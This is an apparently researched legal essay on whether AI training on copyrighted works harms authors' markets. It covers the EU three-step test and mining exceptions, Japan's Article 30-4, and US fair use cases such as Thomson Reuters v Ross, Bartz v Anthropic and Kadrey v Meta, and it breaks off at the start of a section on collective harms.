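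The Spanish Supreme Court went further in April 2012. The owner of a website, megakini.com, had sued Google for showing snippets of his pages in search results and offering stored copies of them, and he wanted the court to stop Google from running its search engine. No exception in Spanish law clearly covered the stored copies. Spain's version of the three-step test forbids interpreting an exception in a way that harms normal exploitation or unreasonably prejudices the author, so on its face it can only narrow exceptions. The Supreme Court thought the test also allowed a judge to consider the limits of the right itself. It dismissed the claim, drawing on general principles of Spanish law against abusing a right and in favour of harmless use of another person's property. The claimant had lost nothing, and most website owners want people to find their sites.

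The approach in *Megakini* seems unlikely to survive as a general method, because two years later, in *ACI Adam*, the Court of Justice said that Article 5(5) does not extend the directive's exceptions. A developer therefore has to fit its copying into the mining exceptions first, and cannot rely on a lack of market harm instead. *Megakini* is still useful as an example of a court that wanted to see some harm. The French court assumed harm from the nature of the technology, whereas the Spanish court looked at the effect on the particular website and found that the use probably helped it.

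The illustrator's chances therefore depend a good deal on which example the judge follows. If the judge considers the whole market for children's book illustrations and presumes that free copying does damage, as the French court did with DVDs, she will need little evidence. If the judge considers only her own illustrations and expects proof, she will have to show how training on them harmed her, which will be hard because one person's work is a tiny part of any training set. Wolters Kluwer supports the narrower view by pointing to Article 5(5), which refers to normal exploitation of "the work", in the singular.

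### A photograph in a training dataset

The first European case to test these ideas on AI training data concerned a stock photograph. LAION, a German non-profit, published a dataset of nearly six billion links to pictures on the web, each with a text description. Companies used it to train image generators, including Stable Diffusion. To build the dataset, LAION downloaded each picture and used software to check whether the description matched. One of the pictures was a photograph by Robert Kneschke. LAION had taken a watermarked preview of it from a stock agency's website, and the agency's terms of use prohibited automated downloading.

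Kneschke sued over that download, and the Hamburg Regional Court dismissed his claim in September 2024. The court applied Germany's version of the Article 3 research exception, from which owners cannot opt out. It also discussed Article 4 without relying on it, and suggested that the agency's prohibition was probably a valid reservation even though it was written in ordinary English.

Kneschke also relied on the three-step test, but the court did not accept that the download conflicted with normal exploitation just because LAION's dataset helped make possible AI-generated pictures that might compete with those of human photographers. LAION had copied the photograph only to compare it with its description, which did not affect what Kneschke could earn from it. The court said that later competition could not provide a clear line between lawful and unlawful uses, because it depended on technological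 developments that nobody could yet foresee.

The Hanseatic Higher Regional Court, also in Hamburg, dismissed Kneschke's appeal in December 2025. It held that LAION could rely on the general mining exception as well as the research one. It was stricter about the opt-out than the first court, finding that Kneschke had not shown that software in 2021 could reliably act on a prohibition written in ordinary language. It too considered only the download's effect on the market, not the effect of what others later did with the dataset. It allowed a further appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

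The first court's reason for ignoring competition gets weaker with time. LAION downloaded the photograph in 2021, when few people expected image generators to take work from photographers. A developer that copies pictures today knows what the model will do, and several years of sales data are available. A court could accept the Hamburg ruling's reasoning about 2021 and still decide differently about a model trained in 2026.

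Separating the download from the later training creates a more lasting obstacle. LAION made the dataset, another company trained the model, and a third may sell the pictures. If a court considers only the harm done by each party's own copies, the dataset maker can say that it sells no pictures and the seller can say that it copied nothing, so nobody is held responsible for the lost commissions. This argument does not help a developer that downloads the works, trains the model and sells the output itself, as the largest companies do.

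Rosati objects that the first court in the Hamburg case accepted LAION as a research organisation without looking closely at what that term means, or at how far such an organisation may collaborate with commercial AI developers. She also thinks the court confused mining with AI training. If commercial developers can obtain data through a friendly non-profit, they can avoid the opt-outs that Article 4 would otherwise make them respect. That would also make it harder to call the research exception a special case.

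### Song lyrics inside a model

GEMA, the German collecting society for songwriters, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs. It chose a case in which it could show copying, since ChatGPT reproduced large parts of the lyrics when users simply asked for them. In November 2025 the Munich Regional Court ruled mostly in GEMA's favour.

OpenAI argued that its models do not store particular texts and only reflect what they have learned from all their training data. The court held that the lyrics were fixed in the models' weights, and that this was a reproduction, because a simple request could make the models output them. It also held that the lyrics in ChatGPT's answers were further reproductions, for which OpenAI, not the user, was responsible. The judgment was open to appeal.

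The court's treatment of the mining exception is the part of the ruling that matters for the three-step test. The court accepted that the exception can cover copies a developer makes while assembling training data, but said it rests on the premise that extracting information from works does not affect the author's interest in exploiting them. When the model keeps the lyrics themselves, that premise fails and the exception no longer applies. Because the court addressed the market question through the meaning of "mining", it did not need to measure a loss. The result is close to *ACI Adam*, since anyone who can get the lyrics from ChatGPT has less reason to get them from a licensed website.

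The Munich and Hamburg rulings can be reconciled. In the Hamburg case, LAION analysed a photograph and kept a link to it, while in the Munich case, OpenAI's models retained song lyrics. An illustrator can use the Munich ruling if she can get the model to produce a near copy of her fox drawing. The ruling doesn't help her if the model only produces new drawings of foxes, because the songwriters' loss came from the copying of their own lyrics.

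### *Like Company v Google*

The Court of Justice could settle much of this for the whole EU, but it has not yet ruled on generative AI. Its first case on the subject is *Like Company v Google*, in which Advocate General Szpunar delivered his opinion on 3 November 2026. According to the Court, the opinion does not bind the judges, who are now deliberating. Cornelißen reported the following day that no date had been set for the judgment.

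Like Company runs a free, advertising-funded website about Lake Balaton in Hungary. *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026) describes the company's main example, an article about a singer who wanted to bring dolphins to the lake. When a user asked Google's Gemini chatbot to summarise the article, Gemini added a 25-metre pool that the article did not mention. Like Company relies on the right that EU law gives press publishers over online uses of their publications, not on copyright in its articles.

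There is also no evidence that Google trained Gemini on these articles. The European Copyright Society, a group of scholars, had called the reference "factually murky" and urged the court to be cautious with it. Szpunar advises the judges not to answer the training questions. He gives his views on them anyway, but warns that some are provisional.

Szpunar's view favours developers. He thinks that the three-step test does not require a narrower reading of the text and data mining exception, and that the exception meets all three conditions even when it covers training.

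This result is surprising given what Szpunar accepts about the market. *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes* (Schrepel, 2026) records every claim the opinion makes about prices, licensing, bargaining and similar matters. Szpunar accepts that a market for training licences already exists and that free training would reduce its revenue. Under the WTO panel's definition, that comes close to describing a conflict with normal exploitation. He also says that individual licences would involve considerable transaction costs, and that copyright does not protect anyone against competition as such, which weakens the case of an illustrator who objects to new pictures rather than unpaid fees.

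The opt-out is probably the best way to reconcile these claims. An owner who wants to sell training licences can reserve the right under Article 4, and developers then need permission. In *Text and Data Mining, Generative AI, and the Copyright Three-Step Test*, Senftleben argues that this opt-out removes the risk of a conflict from the outset. Rosati answers that copyright is not an opt-out system, because the owner has the right without doing anything and a user needs either a licence or a defence.

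The opt-out protects the market only if people can use it, and Schrepel doubts that publishers can. Szpunar says publishers have a strong bargaining position because chatbots need their articles, but he also notes that Google uses the same bots for its chatbot and its search engine. A publisher that blocks them may disappear from search results and lose its readers. Schrepel counts 34 points in the opinion that make claims about the market, 18 of them without a source. The only figure comes from a marketing website, and Google disputes it.

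This objection is strongest for chatbots that fetch articles while answering a question. Cornelißen reports that, for training, Szpunar accepts Google-Extended, a separate setting that lets a website refuse the use of its content to train Gemini. But an opt-out that works for a newspaper may do very little for someone who licenses her work to other people, as the illustrator does. Her pictures are on the websites of publishers, bookshops and fans, and she controls none of those settings. Kneschke was in the same position, since the terms he relied on were the stock agency's.

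Szpunar is more demanding about chatbot answers. He thinks a provider can infringe the press publishers' right if its chatbot gets round a paywall or similar barrier, or if an answer repeats an article's form of expression so recognisably that the user no longer needs the original. Under the second test, substitution matters only if the answer reproduces protected expression. A summary of the bare facts is allowed, even if nobody then visits the website. Rijo reports that, in Szpunar's view, the dolphin summary does not appear to meet the test.

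*Generative AI and the scope of EU copyright law*, a paper about the same case, would give substitution a larger role. It agrees that an output does not infringe merely because people use it instead of the original, but argues that such use is relevant to whether an exception applies and whether the three-step test is met. The illustrator needs something like this argument, because it would let a court weigh the new foxes against applying the training exception even if none of them is a copy. Szpunar's opinion gives her little reason to expect the Court of Justice to adopt it.

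### Japan's version of the third condition

Japan has put part of the three-step test into its training exception. Article 30-4 of its Copyright Act, in force since 2019, lets anyone use a work as far as necessary when the purpose is not to enjoy the thoughts or feelings expressed in it. Data analysis is one of the listed examples, commercial use is allowed, and there is no general opt-out. But the exception does not apply if the use would "unreasonably prejudice the interests of the copyright owner", given the nature and purpose of the work and how it is used.

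Espinosa's question is easy to answer in Japan because the legislature, through the proviso, clearly gives the judgment to the courts. The proviso does not include normal exploitation as a separate condition.

Japan's Agency for Cultural Affairs, which is responsible for copyright, published non-binding guidance on AI in 2024. Under the guidance, the test is whether the use competes with the work in the market or blocks a future way of selling it. Its clearest example is a database that the owner sells for data analysis. A developer who copies it without paying has taken the product that the owner was selling, so the exception does not apply. The guidance says the exception may also be unavailable for a database the owner is likely to sell later, if the developer bypasses a technical block on crawlers to copy the material.

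Requiring an owner to point to a product for data analysis that exists, or that someone is evidently preparing to sell, answers the circularity problem with training licences fairly well. A news archive that sells access to machine-readable articles might meet this requirement, but an illustrator who sells picture books probably would not.

On the illustrator's larger complaint, the guidance accepts that a flood of generated pictures could replace demand for a particular creator's work. But it concludes that this is not unreasonable prejudice if the pictures share only her ideas or style and none of her creative expression. It also records that some of the experts who prepared it disagreed and thought such a loss of demand could be enough to trigger the proviso.

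## Applying the market factor of fair use in the United States

Three American trial judges applied the fourth factor to AI training between February and June 2025 and disagreed about which losses count. An appeals court has since affirmed the earliest ruling. None of the cases involved pictures, so an illustrator has to argue from decisions about legal summaries and books.

Fair use is a defence, so the developer has to prove it. All three judges ruled on summary judgment, which means they decided without a trial because the evidence left no real dispute about the facts that mattered. A side that has gathered no evidence about the market can therefore lose before trial.

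The judges also had to decide whether training was "transformative", meaning that it had a further purpose or a different character from the original work. This question belongs to the first factor, but it affects the fourth because a copy that serves a different purpose is less likely to substitute for the original in the market.

### Thomson Reuters v Ross

Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a database that lawyers pay to search. Anyone may copy the judicial opinions in it, but Thomson Reuters claims copyright in the headnotes, which are short summaries Westlaw's editors write of the points of law in each opinion.

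The start-up Ross Intelligence wanted to build a search engine that would answer legal questions with passages from judicial opinions. It asked to license Westlaw's content, but Thomson Reuters refused because Ross was a competitor. Ross then bought about 25,000 training memos from a company called LegalEase. Each memo paired a legal question with four to six passages from opinions, graded from "great" to "irrelevant". LegalEase's writers had based thousands of the questions on headnotes. Ross's software learned from the memos which passages answer which questions, but it never showed a headnote to a user.

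In 2023, Stephanos Bibas, an appeals judge sitting in a Delaware trial court, decided that a jury should hear most of the dispute between Thomson Reuters and Ross Intelligence. He changed his mind in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* (Bibas, 2025) and ruled for Thomson Reuters on fair use. He found that Ross had infringed 2,243 headnotes and identified two markets that the copying could harm.

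In Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence, Judge Bibas considered the market for legal research platforms, where Ross meant to replace Westlaw, and a potential market for data to train legal AI systems. He did not think it mattered whether Thomson Reuters had ever used its headnotes for AI training. Ross had the burden of proof and had not shown that "these markets do not exist and would not be affected".

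His discussion of the fourth factor contains no sales figures. The Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit affirmed the ruling on 29 September 2026 and described more of the commercial evidence. Writing for the three judges in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, Montgomery-Reeves (2026) said that Ross had run advertisements comparing itself with Westlaw at similar prices, that its executives hoped lawyers would use it as a substitute, and that some law firms had switched.

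The court accepted that training was an intermediate step, but it was a step towards a rival service. According to TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026), the judges called the use "minimally transformative at best".

An illustrator can take some encouragement from this case. Ross's search engine showed users only judicial opinions, not the headnotes that Thomson Reuters owned. Bibas decided the third factor, the amount taken, in Ross's favour for that reason, but he still counted the competition with Westlaw as harm. An illustrator's lost commissions seem similar to lost Westlaw subscriptions, even if the image generator never copies a fox picture.

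But Ross copied from one rival to enter that rival's market. A developer that trains on billions of pictures has no such obvious target, and the illustrator would have to show that its product competes in her market. Both courts also kept generative AI out of their decisions. Bibas wrote that only non-generative AI was before him, and Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that the appeals court took care to make the same point. Thomson Reuters had asked for this restraint. In its brief, quoted in Practice Source's *Thomson Reuters blasts appeal in dispute over Westlaw copying*, it accepted that training might be fair use in other circumstances.

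Commentators have nonetheless drawn broad lessons from the ruling. Madigan (2026), writing for the Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, titled an article *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*. Authors Alliance (2026) complains in *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* that the court did fair use a disservice. Mills (2026), in *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist*, reports a general rule that training is not fair use wherever a licensing market exists or is emerging. The court's own summary of its holding is narrower, resting on Ross's ambition to compete directly with Westlaw and its use of the headnotes for "a highly similar purpose".

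### ASTM v UpCodes

Less than six months earlier, the Third Circuit had sided with UpCodes, a company that published whole technical standards word for word. ASTM writes the standards and charges for access to them. Governments often make these standards part of their building codes, so builders may have to pay to read rules they must obey. UpCodes put the adopted standards online for free.

ASTM sued and asked for a preliminary injunction, an order to take the standards down before trial. The trial court refused because it thought UpCodes was likely to win on fair use, and the Third Circuit affirmed on 7 April 2026. The law firm Sterne Kessler explains that UpCodes had a distinct purpose, telling people "only what the law is", and that ASTM had failed to prove that UpCodes was taking over its market. Another firm, Reed Smith, notes that UpCodes posts only versions that have become law, which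 are usually not the latest editions. An engineer who wants the latest edition still has a reason to buy it from ASTM.

In the transcript of the Ross hearing at the Third Circuit (2026), Ross's lawyer opens by arguing that UpCodes should decide the appeal in Ross's favour. The amount of copying supported his argument, since UpCodes had published entire standards and Ross had published no headnotes. But Sterne Kessler reports that Ross conceded that its product and Westlaw were "at some level" the same to a user. UpCodes did not concede any such similarity to ASTM's business, and the evidence did not show one.

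The amount of copied text that reaches the public is a poor guide to market harm. UpCodes is a weaker precedent than Ross, though, because the court was only predicting who would win, and ASTM could still produce evidence of lost sales later in the case.

### Bartz v Anthropic

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, built a digital library of books. It downloaded more than seven million pirated copies. It also bought millions of printed books, cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw away the paper. It then trained its models on selections from this library. Three authors, including the novelist Andrea Bartz, sued the company in San Francisco.

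In June 2025 Judge William Alsup considered each kind of copying separately. He held that training was fair use and called it "exceedingly transformative". The authors suing Anthropic complained that Claude would help people write huge numbers of competing books. They did not claim that Claude had given users infringing copies of their own books, which Anthropic used software to prevent.

Judge Alsup answered that the plaintiffs might as well complain about teaching schoolchildren to write, since that also produces competing works. In his view, copyright law does not protect authors from this kind of competition. He relied on the comparison with human learning and examined no sales figures. If he is right, evidence that generated pictures have halved an illustrator's commissions would make no difference to the fourth factor.

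He also approved scanning purchased books, because Anthropic had paid for each copy and only replaced paper with a digital file. He refused to approve the pirated library, because each pirated book took the place of one that Anthropic could have bought, and later use for training did not excuse the download.

Anthropic settled that remaining claim for $1.5 billion before trial, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 books. Mills reports that the court gave final approval in July 2026, that Anthropic must destroy the pirated files, and that lawyers in other cases already cite the amount per book as a benchmark.

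Anthropic's settlement is a bad benchmark for the price of a training licence. Judge Alsup had already held that training itself was lawful, so Anthropic was paying to end a piracy claim. American law allows damages of up to $150,000 for each wilfully infringed work, even if the owner cannot prove any loss. At that rate, damages for 480,000 books could have reached $72 billion. The threat of such damages can explain a payment of $3,000 for a book that costs $20 in a shop.

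The settlement also covered only books registered with the Copyright Office in time, because statutory damages require registration. An illustrator whose registered picture book is found in a pirated library therefore has a strong claim, regardless of any effect on the market for illustrations. Bartz offers her very little support for a claim over unregistered drawings that a developer copied from her public website.

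### Kadrey v Meta

Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria of the same court reached the same result on training, but for very different reasons. Thirteen authors, including Richard Kadrey and the comedian Sarah Silverman, had sued Meta for training its Llama models on books from pirate libraries. Chhabria agreed that the training was highly transformative, but he thought market harm should usually matter more.

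In Kadrey v. Meta, Judge Chhabria rejected the claim that Llama's output replaced the plaintiffs' books by copying them. Even with prompts designed to extract text, the experts could not get Llama to produce more than about 50 words from any of the books, which is too little to substitute for reading one.

Chhabria considered market dilution a much more promising argument and thought it could often defeat a fair use defence. He called Alsup's comparison with schoolchildren inapt, because one person with a language model can produce countless competing works with very little time or creativity. He expected the damage to vary between books. Robert Caro's famous biography of Lyndon Johnson might keep its readers, for instance, while lesser-known ones lost theirs.

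But the authors had barely made the argument, and they offered no meaningful evidence for it. Meta's expert had analysed sales of their books and found no sign that Llama had reduced them. The authors had no analysis of their own to rebut this. They had not shown what competing books people were producing with Llama, or how those books affected sales of theirs. They also had not compared the threat from a model trained on their books with the threat from a model built without them. That last comparison measures the training contribution, which is probably the hardest part to prove.

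Chhabria therefore ruled for Meta. He stressed that his decision bound only these thirteen authors and did not establish that Meta's training was lawful. He also wrote that training without permission would be illegal in many circumstances. These remarks carry limited legal weight because he did not need them to rule for Meta. They are more useful as a guide to the evidence that future plaintiffs should bring.

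Meta and Ross both had the burden of proving fair use, and in both cases there was little evidence about the market. Bibas counted the missing evidence against Ross, which had not shown that the relevant markets were unaffected. But Meta produced a sales analysis, so Chhabria counted what was still missing against the authors suing Meta. A developer can win with a study showing no harm if nobody rebuts it, even if the study measures only past sales and reveals little about the future.

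### The Copyright Office's view

The U.S. Copyright Office released a pre-publication version of its report on AI training in May 2025, about six weeks before the two book rulings. Under the fourth factor, the Office recognises lost sales, market dilution and lost licensing opportunities. Alsup rejected both dilution and lost licensing as harms from training, while Chhabria rejected lost licensing but accepted dilution in principle.

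The Office expects some training to be fair use and some not. Noncommercial research that does not let users obtain parts of the copied works is likely to qualify. A commercial developer is unlikely to qualify if it copies works from pirate sources to generate competing content when licences are reasonably available. Most disputes will fall between these two cases.

Courts do not have to follow the Copyright Office's report. It relies on public comments and legal analysis, and does not measure how much anyone has lost. It also may not reflect the government's position, because the Trump administration dismissed the head of the Office, Shira Perlmutter, the day after the report appeared.

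### Whether lost training licences count

A claim for lost training licence fees is circular, since a fee is owed only if the use needs permission. American courts dealt with this problem in a case about scientists at the oil company Texaco, who had photocopied journal articles. Publishers were already selling licences for such copies through a central agency. In 1994 the Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit, which covers New York, counted the lost fees as market harm. Its decision established the rule that only traditional, reasonable or likely licensing markets count.

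Twenty years later, the same court considered HathiTrust, a group of libraries that had scanned millions of books so that people could search them. This time it refused to count the fees that authors might have charged as market harm, because the search index was transformative and did not replace the books. Copyright owners have no right to charge for a transformative use just because someone might pay.

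The AI rulings fit this pattern closely:

| Ruling | Was the training transformative? | Did lost training licences count? |
|---|---|---|
| Ross, trial court | No | Yes, even if the market was only potential |
| Ross, appeals court | Minimally at best | Yes, because a market was developing |
| Bartz | Yes | No, even if a market could develop |
| Kadrey | Yes | No, because counting them would be circular |

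A judge who finds that training is transformative will probably ignore the lost fees, and a judge who does not will probably count them. This removes the circularity from the fourth factor but makes the outcome depend mostly on the first. It also risks circularity in the opposite direction. Alsup reasoned that authors cannot expect payment for a fair use, yet whether the use is fair depends partly on what they lose. His reasoning works only if the purpose of the training can establish fair use before the court considers the market.

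Ross's purpose was fairly clear, because a legal search engine does much the same job as Westlaw. The purpose of a picture generator is harder to classify. Its developer can say that training extracts patterns from pictures, while an illustrator can say that its purpose is to make pictures for people who would otherwise pay her. Both descriptions are accurate, and the court's choice between them may decide whether her lost fees count as market harm.

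The Third Circuit also relied on evidence that does not depend on how the legal question is answered. In the passages Mills quotes, the judges found that the market for headnotes as training text was "rapidly developing" and noted that Thomson Reuters already trained its own AI products on them. When a company trains on its own material, it shows that the material is valuable for training, whatever the law requires of others. Japan's guidance relies on similar evidence.

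The weakness in this reasoning is that Thomson Reuters had refused to sell Ross a licence. JD Supra's *What Thomson Reuters v. Ross Does and Doesn’t Say About Fair Use* quotes Ross's argument that Thomson Reuters "never would participate" in a market for training data. Thomson Reuters therefore lost the advantage of being the only company that could train on its headnotes, which is a loss from competition rather than the loss of a fee from Ross. Thomson Reuters could answer that copying by other developers would still destroy any chance of selling the data to someone else.

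The Copyright Office takes a middle position on lost licence fees. It would count them against the developer where licences are available or likely to become available, but where the obstacles to licensing are insurmountable, it sees no working market to harm. This approach would help owners of large collections more than individual artists. A stock picture agency can license a million images to a developer under one contract, but an illustrator with 300 drawings may find no buyer willing to negotiate. She could then have a weaker claim to lost fees than the agency, even if she is among those AI harms most.

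### The OpenAI cases in New York

The next major ruling is likely to come from Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan. In April 2025 a judicial panel combined about a dozen lawsuits against OpenAI and its partner Microsoft in his court, including those of the Authors Guild and *The New York Times*. The parties asked Stein in September 2026 to decide fair use and related claims without a trial, according to *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026). He had not ruled when Hendrix wrote on 11 November.

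Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* that the publishers assert rights in 10.8 million works. Statutory damages ordinarily start at $750 per infringed work, so the total could exceed $8 billion if every claim succeeded and each work counted separately. The total could be much lower, because US law treats all the parts of a compilation as one work when calculating these damages.

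On 6 November, Stein allowed 56 amicus briefs, which are arguments from people and organisations that are not parties to the case. The Copyright Alliance, the Association of American Publishers and the economist Joseph Stiglitz are among those who support the plaintiffs. The American Library Association, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the image-generation company Midjourney support OpenAI and Microsoft.

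The Justice Department also supports the developers. Law360's *DOJ Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Fair Use Defense In NYT IP Case* reports that the department told Stein that training on copyrighted texts should not expose developers to broad liability. This position is in tension with the Copyright Office's willingness to count dilution and lost licences as market harm.

The number of briefs is not evidence of market harm, and both sides choose which ones to publicise. On 30 October, OpenAI published excerpts from 20 filings that supported it. Rijo points out that the selection did not mention any brief for the news organisations and left out the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia and supports neither side. Wikimedia thinks the training was probably fair use, but that it is probably not fair use when ChatGPT fetches web pages and reproduces them in answers. Advocate General Szpunar makes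 a similar distinction between training and fetching in *Like Company*.

Some of the filings address the questions that divided the earlier judges. According to Hendrix, the Creative Artists Agency and the Human Consent Foundation argue that training licences are workable, which would help the plaintiffs show that a real market exists. Rijo notes that several briefs argue against the dilution theory. One study of the book market is already no longer part of the case.

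Stein must follow the Second Circuit, but not the Third Circuit or the California judges. If he finds the training transformative, the HathiTrust decision gives him a strong reason to disregard lost licence fees. If he does not, the Texaco decision favours the publishers, who can point to actual licence sales. OpenAI has bought licences from News Corp and the Associated Press, and *The New York Times* licensed its articles to Amazon for AI uses in 2025. OpenAI can reply that the prices of such deals also reflect legal risk and access to new articles.

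## Deciding whether competition without copying counts

Evidence that AI has reduced an illustrator's commissions matters in court only if the law counts competition from pictures that don't copy anything. Anyone applying the tests therefore has to settle this question before measuring anything. No treaty addresses it directly, and no appeals court has decided it for generative AI.

Much of the argument in the New York OpenAI litigation is about this question. Kang cites a tally in which at least 44 of the 56 outside briefs discuss market dilution. Of the 56, 29 support the plaintiffs, 19 support the defendants and 8 support neither. In its motion in the book cases, OpenAI (2026) calls dilution "not legally cognizable", meaning a court should disregard such losses however large they are.

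### Functional substitution

A 2026 law journal article, *The three‐step test in international copyright*, argues for restricting broad training exceptions. Its authors propose a test called functional substitution, under which outputs that copy nothing can still conflict with the normal exploitation of human works. A summary on the Wolters Kluwer copyright blog gives three indicators:

1. The outputs serve the same purpose as the human works, such as illustrating a picture book.
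2. Users regard the two as interchangeable.
3. The outputs cause a lasting or foreseeable fall in demand for human works across a defined market segment.

A talented new illustrator would meet the first two indicators, since publishers hire her for the same job and may like her pictures just as much. The third indicator therefore has to separate generative AI from ordinary competition. One new illustrator rarely lowers demand for other illustrators' work, but a very cheap picture generator might.

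Whoever applies the indicators must decide how far demand has to fall, and whether it has fallen that far may depend on how they define the segment. For example, orders might fall by 5% across all illustration but by 60% for watercolour animals in picture books. The indicators also do not test whether demand would have fallen as much if the model had been built from other pictures.

The blog summary cites Amazon's decision to restrict self-publishing on its Kindle platform, because of a flood of AI-generated books, as a concrete sign of functional substitution. The decision is good evidence that supply grew but weak evidence of the third indicator, because books can be listed for sale without anyone buying them.

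The article quotes Judge Chhabria's opinion in *Kadrey* that "indirect substitution is still substitution". The main reason for treating AI differently from human competitors is its speed and scale, which both Chhabria and the Copyright Office stressed.

Entertainment unions told the New York court about a prediction by an early OpenAI employee. In the passage Kang reproduces, the employee expected better models to make genre fiction authors worry "about us substituting for them on Amazon". The remark suggests that someone at OpenAI foresaw displacement, which would help with the third indicator. But the employee was using "substituting" as an economist would, so the remark does not settle whether the law should count the loss.

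In music, dilution can cost right holders money even when audiences still like their work. Streaming services such as Spotify pay them royalties in proportion to their share of plays. If generated songs take 3% of plays and the total paid out stays the same, everyone else loses 3% of their royalties. Music publishers suing Anthropic make this argument, according to the *Amicus Curiae Brief of the Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026). The EFF, a digital rights group, replies that the court has to judge Anthropic's copying of lyrics to build a general text tool, not the songs that other people later write with it.

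### One work or a whole genre

The EU version of the three-step test forbids conflict with a normal exploitation of "the work". In his post for Wolters Kluwer, Senftleben argues that the singular matters. A generated romance novel competes slightly with every other romance novel, and no author can show that it has taken over her own novel's market. His editorial *GenAI and the Copyright Three-Step Test* therefore rates the chances of proving a conflict as slim.

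The wording supports him less than it seems to. Article 13 of TRIPS also refers to "the work", but the WTO panel in the music case added up potential royalties from restaurants, bars and shops across the United States without requiring proof of losses for any particular song. Small losses can therefore together amount to a conflict, at least when each falls on a work that somebody used.

But the singular "work" does exclude the illustrator's lost commissions, since no existing work has lost sales or value. A study of dilution should therefore separate sales of existing works from orders for new ones, because the legal case for counting lost sales of existing works is considerably better.

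### Competition that authors could never stop

Senftleben's other objection would hold even if the treaty said "works". Authors have never had a right to stop others from competing with them by using the same ideas, concepts or styles, so in his view income that depends on the absence of such competition cannot be part of the normal exploitation of a work.

American critics of dilution make much the same argument about fair use. The *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation and Chamber of Progress* (2026), filed in a case about the Mosaic language models, uses Julia Quinn's *Bridgerton* novels as an example. Suppose a developer trains a model on one of them, among millions of other works, and readers then buy generated romances instead of hers. Quinn may lose money, but she has no claim unless a generated book is substantially similar to one of her own.

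Authors Alliance, which represents authors who favour broad fair use, calls dilution "ordinary competition". The R Street Institute, an American think tank, makes the same objection in *Market Dilution or Market Delusion* (2026), subtitled "Competition Is Not Infringement". The article *Fair Use and the Origin of AI Training* goes further and argues that the Copyright Office's theory of harm across a whole genre is unconstitutional.

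The best reply is that counting Quinn's loss would not give her control over romance novels. Anyone could still write one, and a developer could still generate them with a model trained on licensed or out-of-copyright books. Her loss would matter only in deciding whether the developer may copy *her* novels without paying, and copyright already lets her control copying. The courts in *Ross* reasoned similarly when they counted competition from a search engine that never showed users a headnote.

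This reply implies that if two models wrote equally good Regency romances and reduced Quinn's sales by the same amount, only the model trained on her books would be unlawful. That fits copyright's longstanding distinction between copying and arriving at the same result independently, though it may seem strange. It also means that a court should count only the harm attributable to training on the disputed works. If the developer could have built an equally good model without them, that harm may be very small.

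#### Whether the rule would spread

Authors Alliance also warns that a legal rule "does not stay attached to the technology that prompted it". The EFF and Chamber of Progress illustrate the danger with Naomi Novik, a best-selling fantasy writer who told Congress in 2014 that she had learned her craft by writing fan fiction. Her fan fiction borrowed characters and worlds from existing stories, and she later published novels that compete with other fantasy books. If later competition counts against a use, those novels might have counted against her fan fiction.

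Supporters of dilution can answer that one fan writer hardly affects the market for fantasy. But the fourth factor also considers the effect of widespread conduct, and fan fiction is already widespread. A court that accepted dilution would probably have to limit it to copying that lets a single copier produce enormous numbers of competing works. That limit is workable, but the court would be inventing it, and both the EFF and the Justice Department think Congress should make new rules for new technology.

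Chamber of Progress and the EFF also question whether a developer should be responsible for what its customers make. In *Cox v. Sony* (2026), the Supreme Court held that a company does not infringe merely by offering the public a service that it knows some customers will use to infringe. It would be odd if the same company could lose its fair use defence because customers used its service to write books that infringe nothing. This argument is most persuasive for a developer that releases model weights for others to run, and less persuasive for one that runs the model itself and sells pictures or text to each customer. In either case, the developer's own copying during training still needs a legal justification.

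Both groups also compare AI with photography, which portrait painters feared but which later gave them a new income from reproductions. R Street tells a similar story about the video recorder. These examples caution against predicting ruin too early, but neither invention required its maker to copy the works it would compete with. They also concern how much harm occurred, which has to be measured.

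### The U.S. government's position

The U.S. Department of Justice filed its *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026) in the OpenAI case on 1 September. The statement calls Chhabria's reasoning "deeply flawed", mainly because he treated training and output as one continuous use. The department relies on the Supreme Court's 2023 *Warhol* decision, which requires courts to analyse the specific use that the plaintiff complains about.

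It argues that training cannot supply anyone with a substitute for a *New York Times* article, because training reveals nothing to the public. Output does reach the public, but under this argument it can cause the relevant kind of harm only if it is substantially similar to protected parts of an original. A new article in the same genre lacks that similarity, so dilution cannot enter the analysis at either stage.

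The department uses the example of the novelist and essayist Joan Didion to show where Chhabria's logic might lead. As a teenager, she typed out Ernest Hemingway's stories to learn how the sentences worked. The department argues that if learning and later writing were a single use, she would have owed Hemingway something every time she published.

The example is overstated. Under Chhabria's approach, only the typing could infringe, and her later books would just be evidence of its effect on the market. One teenager's private copies would have had almost no effect, so she would easily have passed his test. The example is a stronger objection to the claim that output by itself infringes, which supporters of dilution do not need to make.

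The department also treats output inconsistently. It calls harm from future outputs "simply not relevant" to training, but the public benefits it lists for training include help with writing stories, composing songs and editing articles, all of which come from output. It likewise describes the purpose of training by what the finished model can do. If a court considers the model's future uses when it looks for benefits, it has no obvious reason to ignore the losses those same uses cause. The department's fallback argument, that the benefits would outweigh any competitive harm, is more consistent.

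In the filing, the department expressly rejects the Copyright Office's view of dilution and says it deserves no deference. The government's stated interests in the matter include American leadership in AI and national security. The department fears that licence fees would favour the largest technology companies, which can afford them, and old media companies, which own the most text.

Judge Stein does not have to follow any of this. The filing is also narrower than some summaries suggest, because it concerns training on text and leaves the lawfulness of particular outputs to be decided case by case. Still, it is right that Chhabria developed the theory without proper briefing from the parties and seemed to concede that it had "never made a difference in a case before".

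### Losses that belong to nobody in particular

*Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* (Sag, 2026) supports neither party. Sag, a law professor at Emory University, considers individual rights "a poor fit" for "speculative collective harms".

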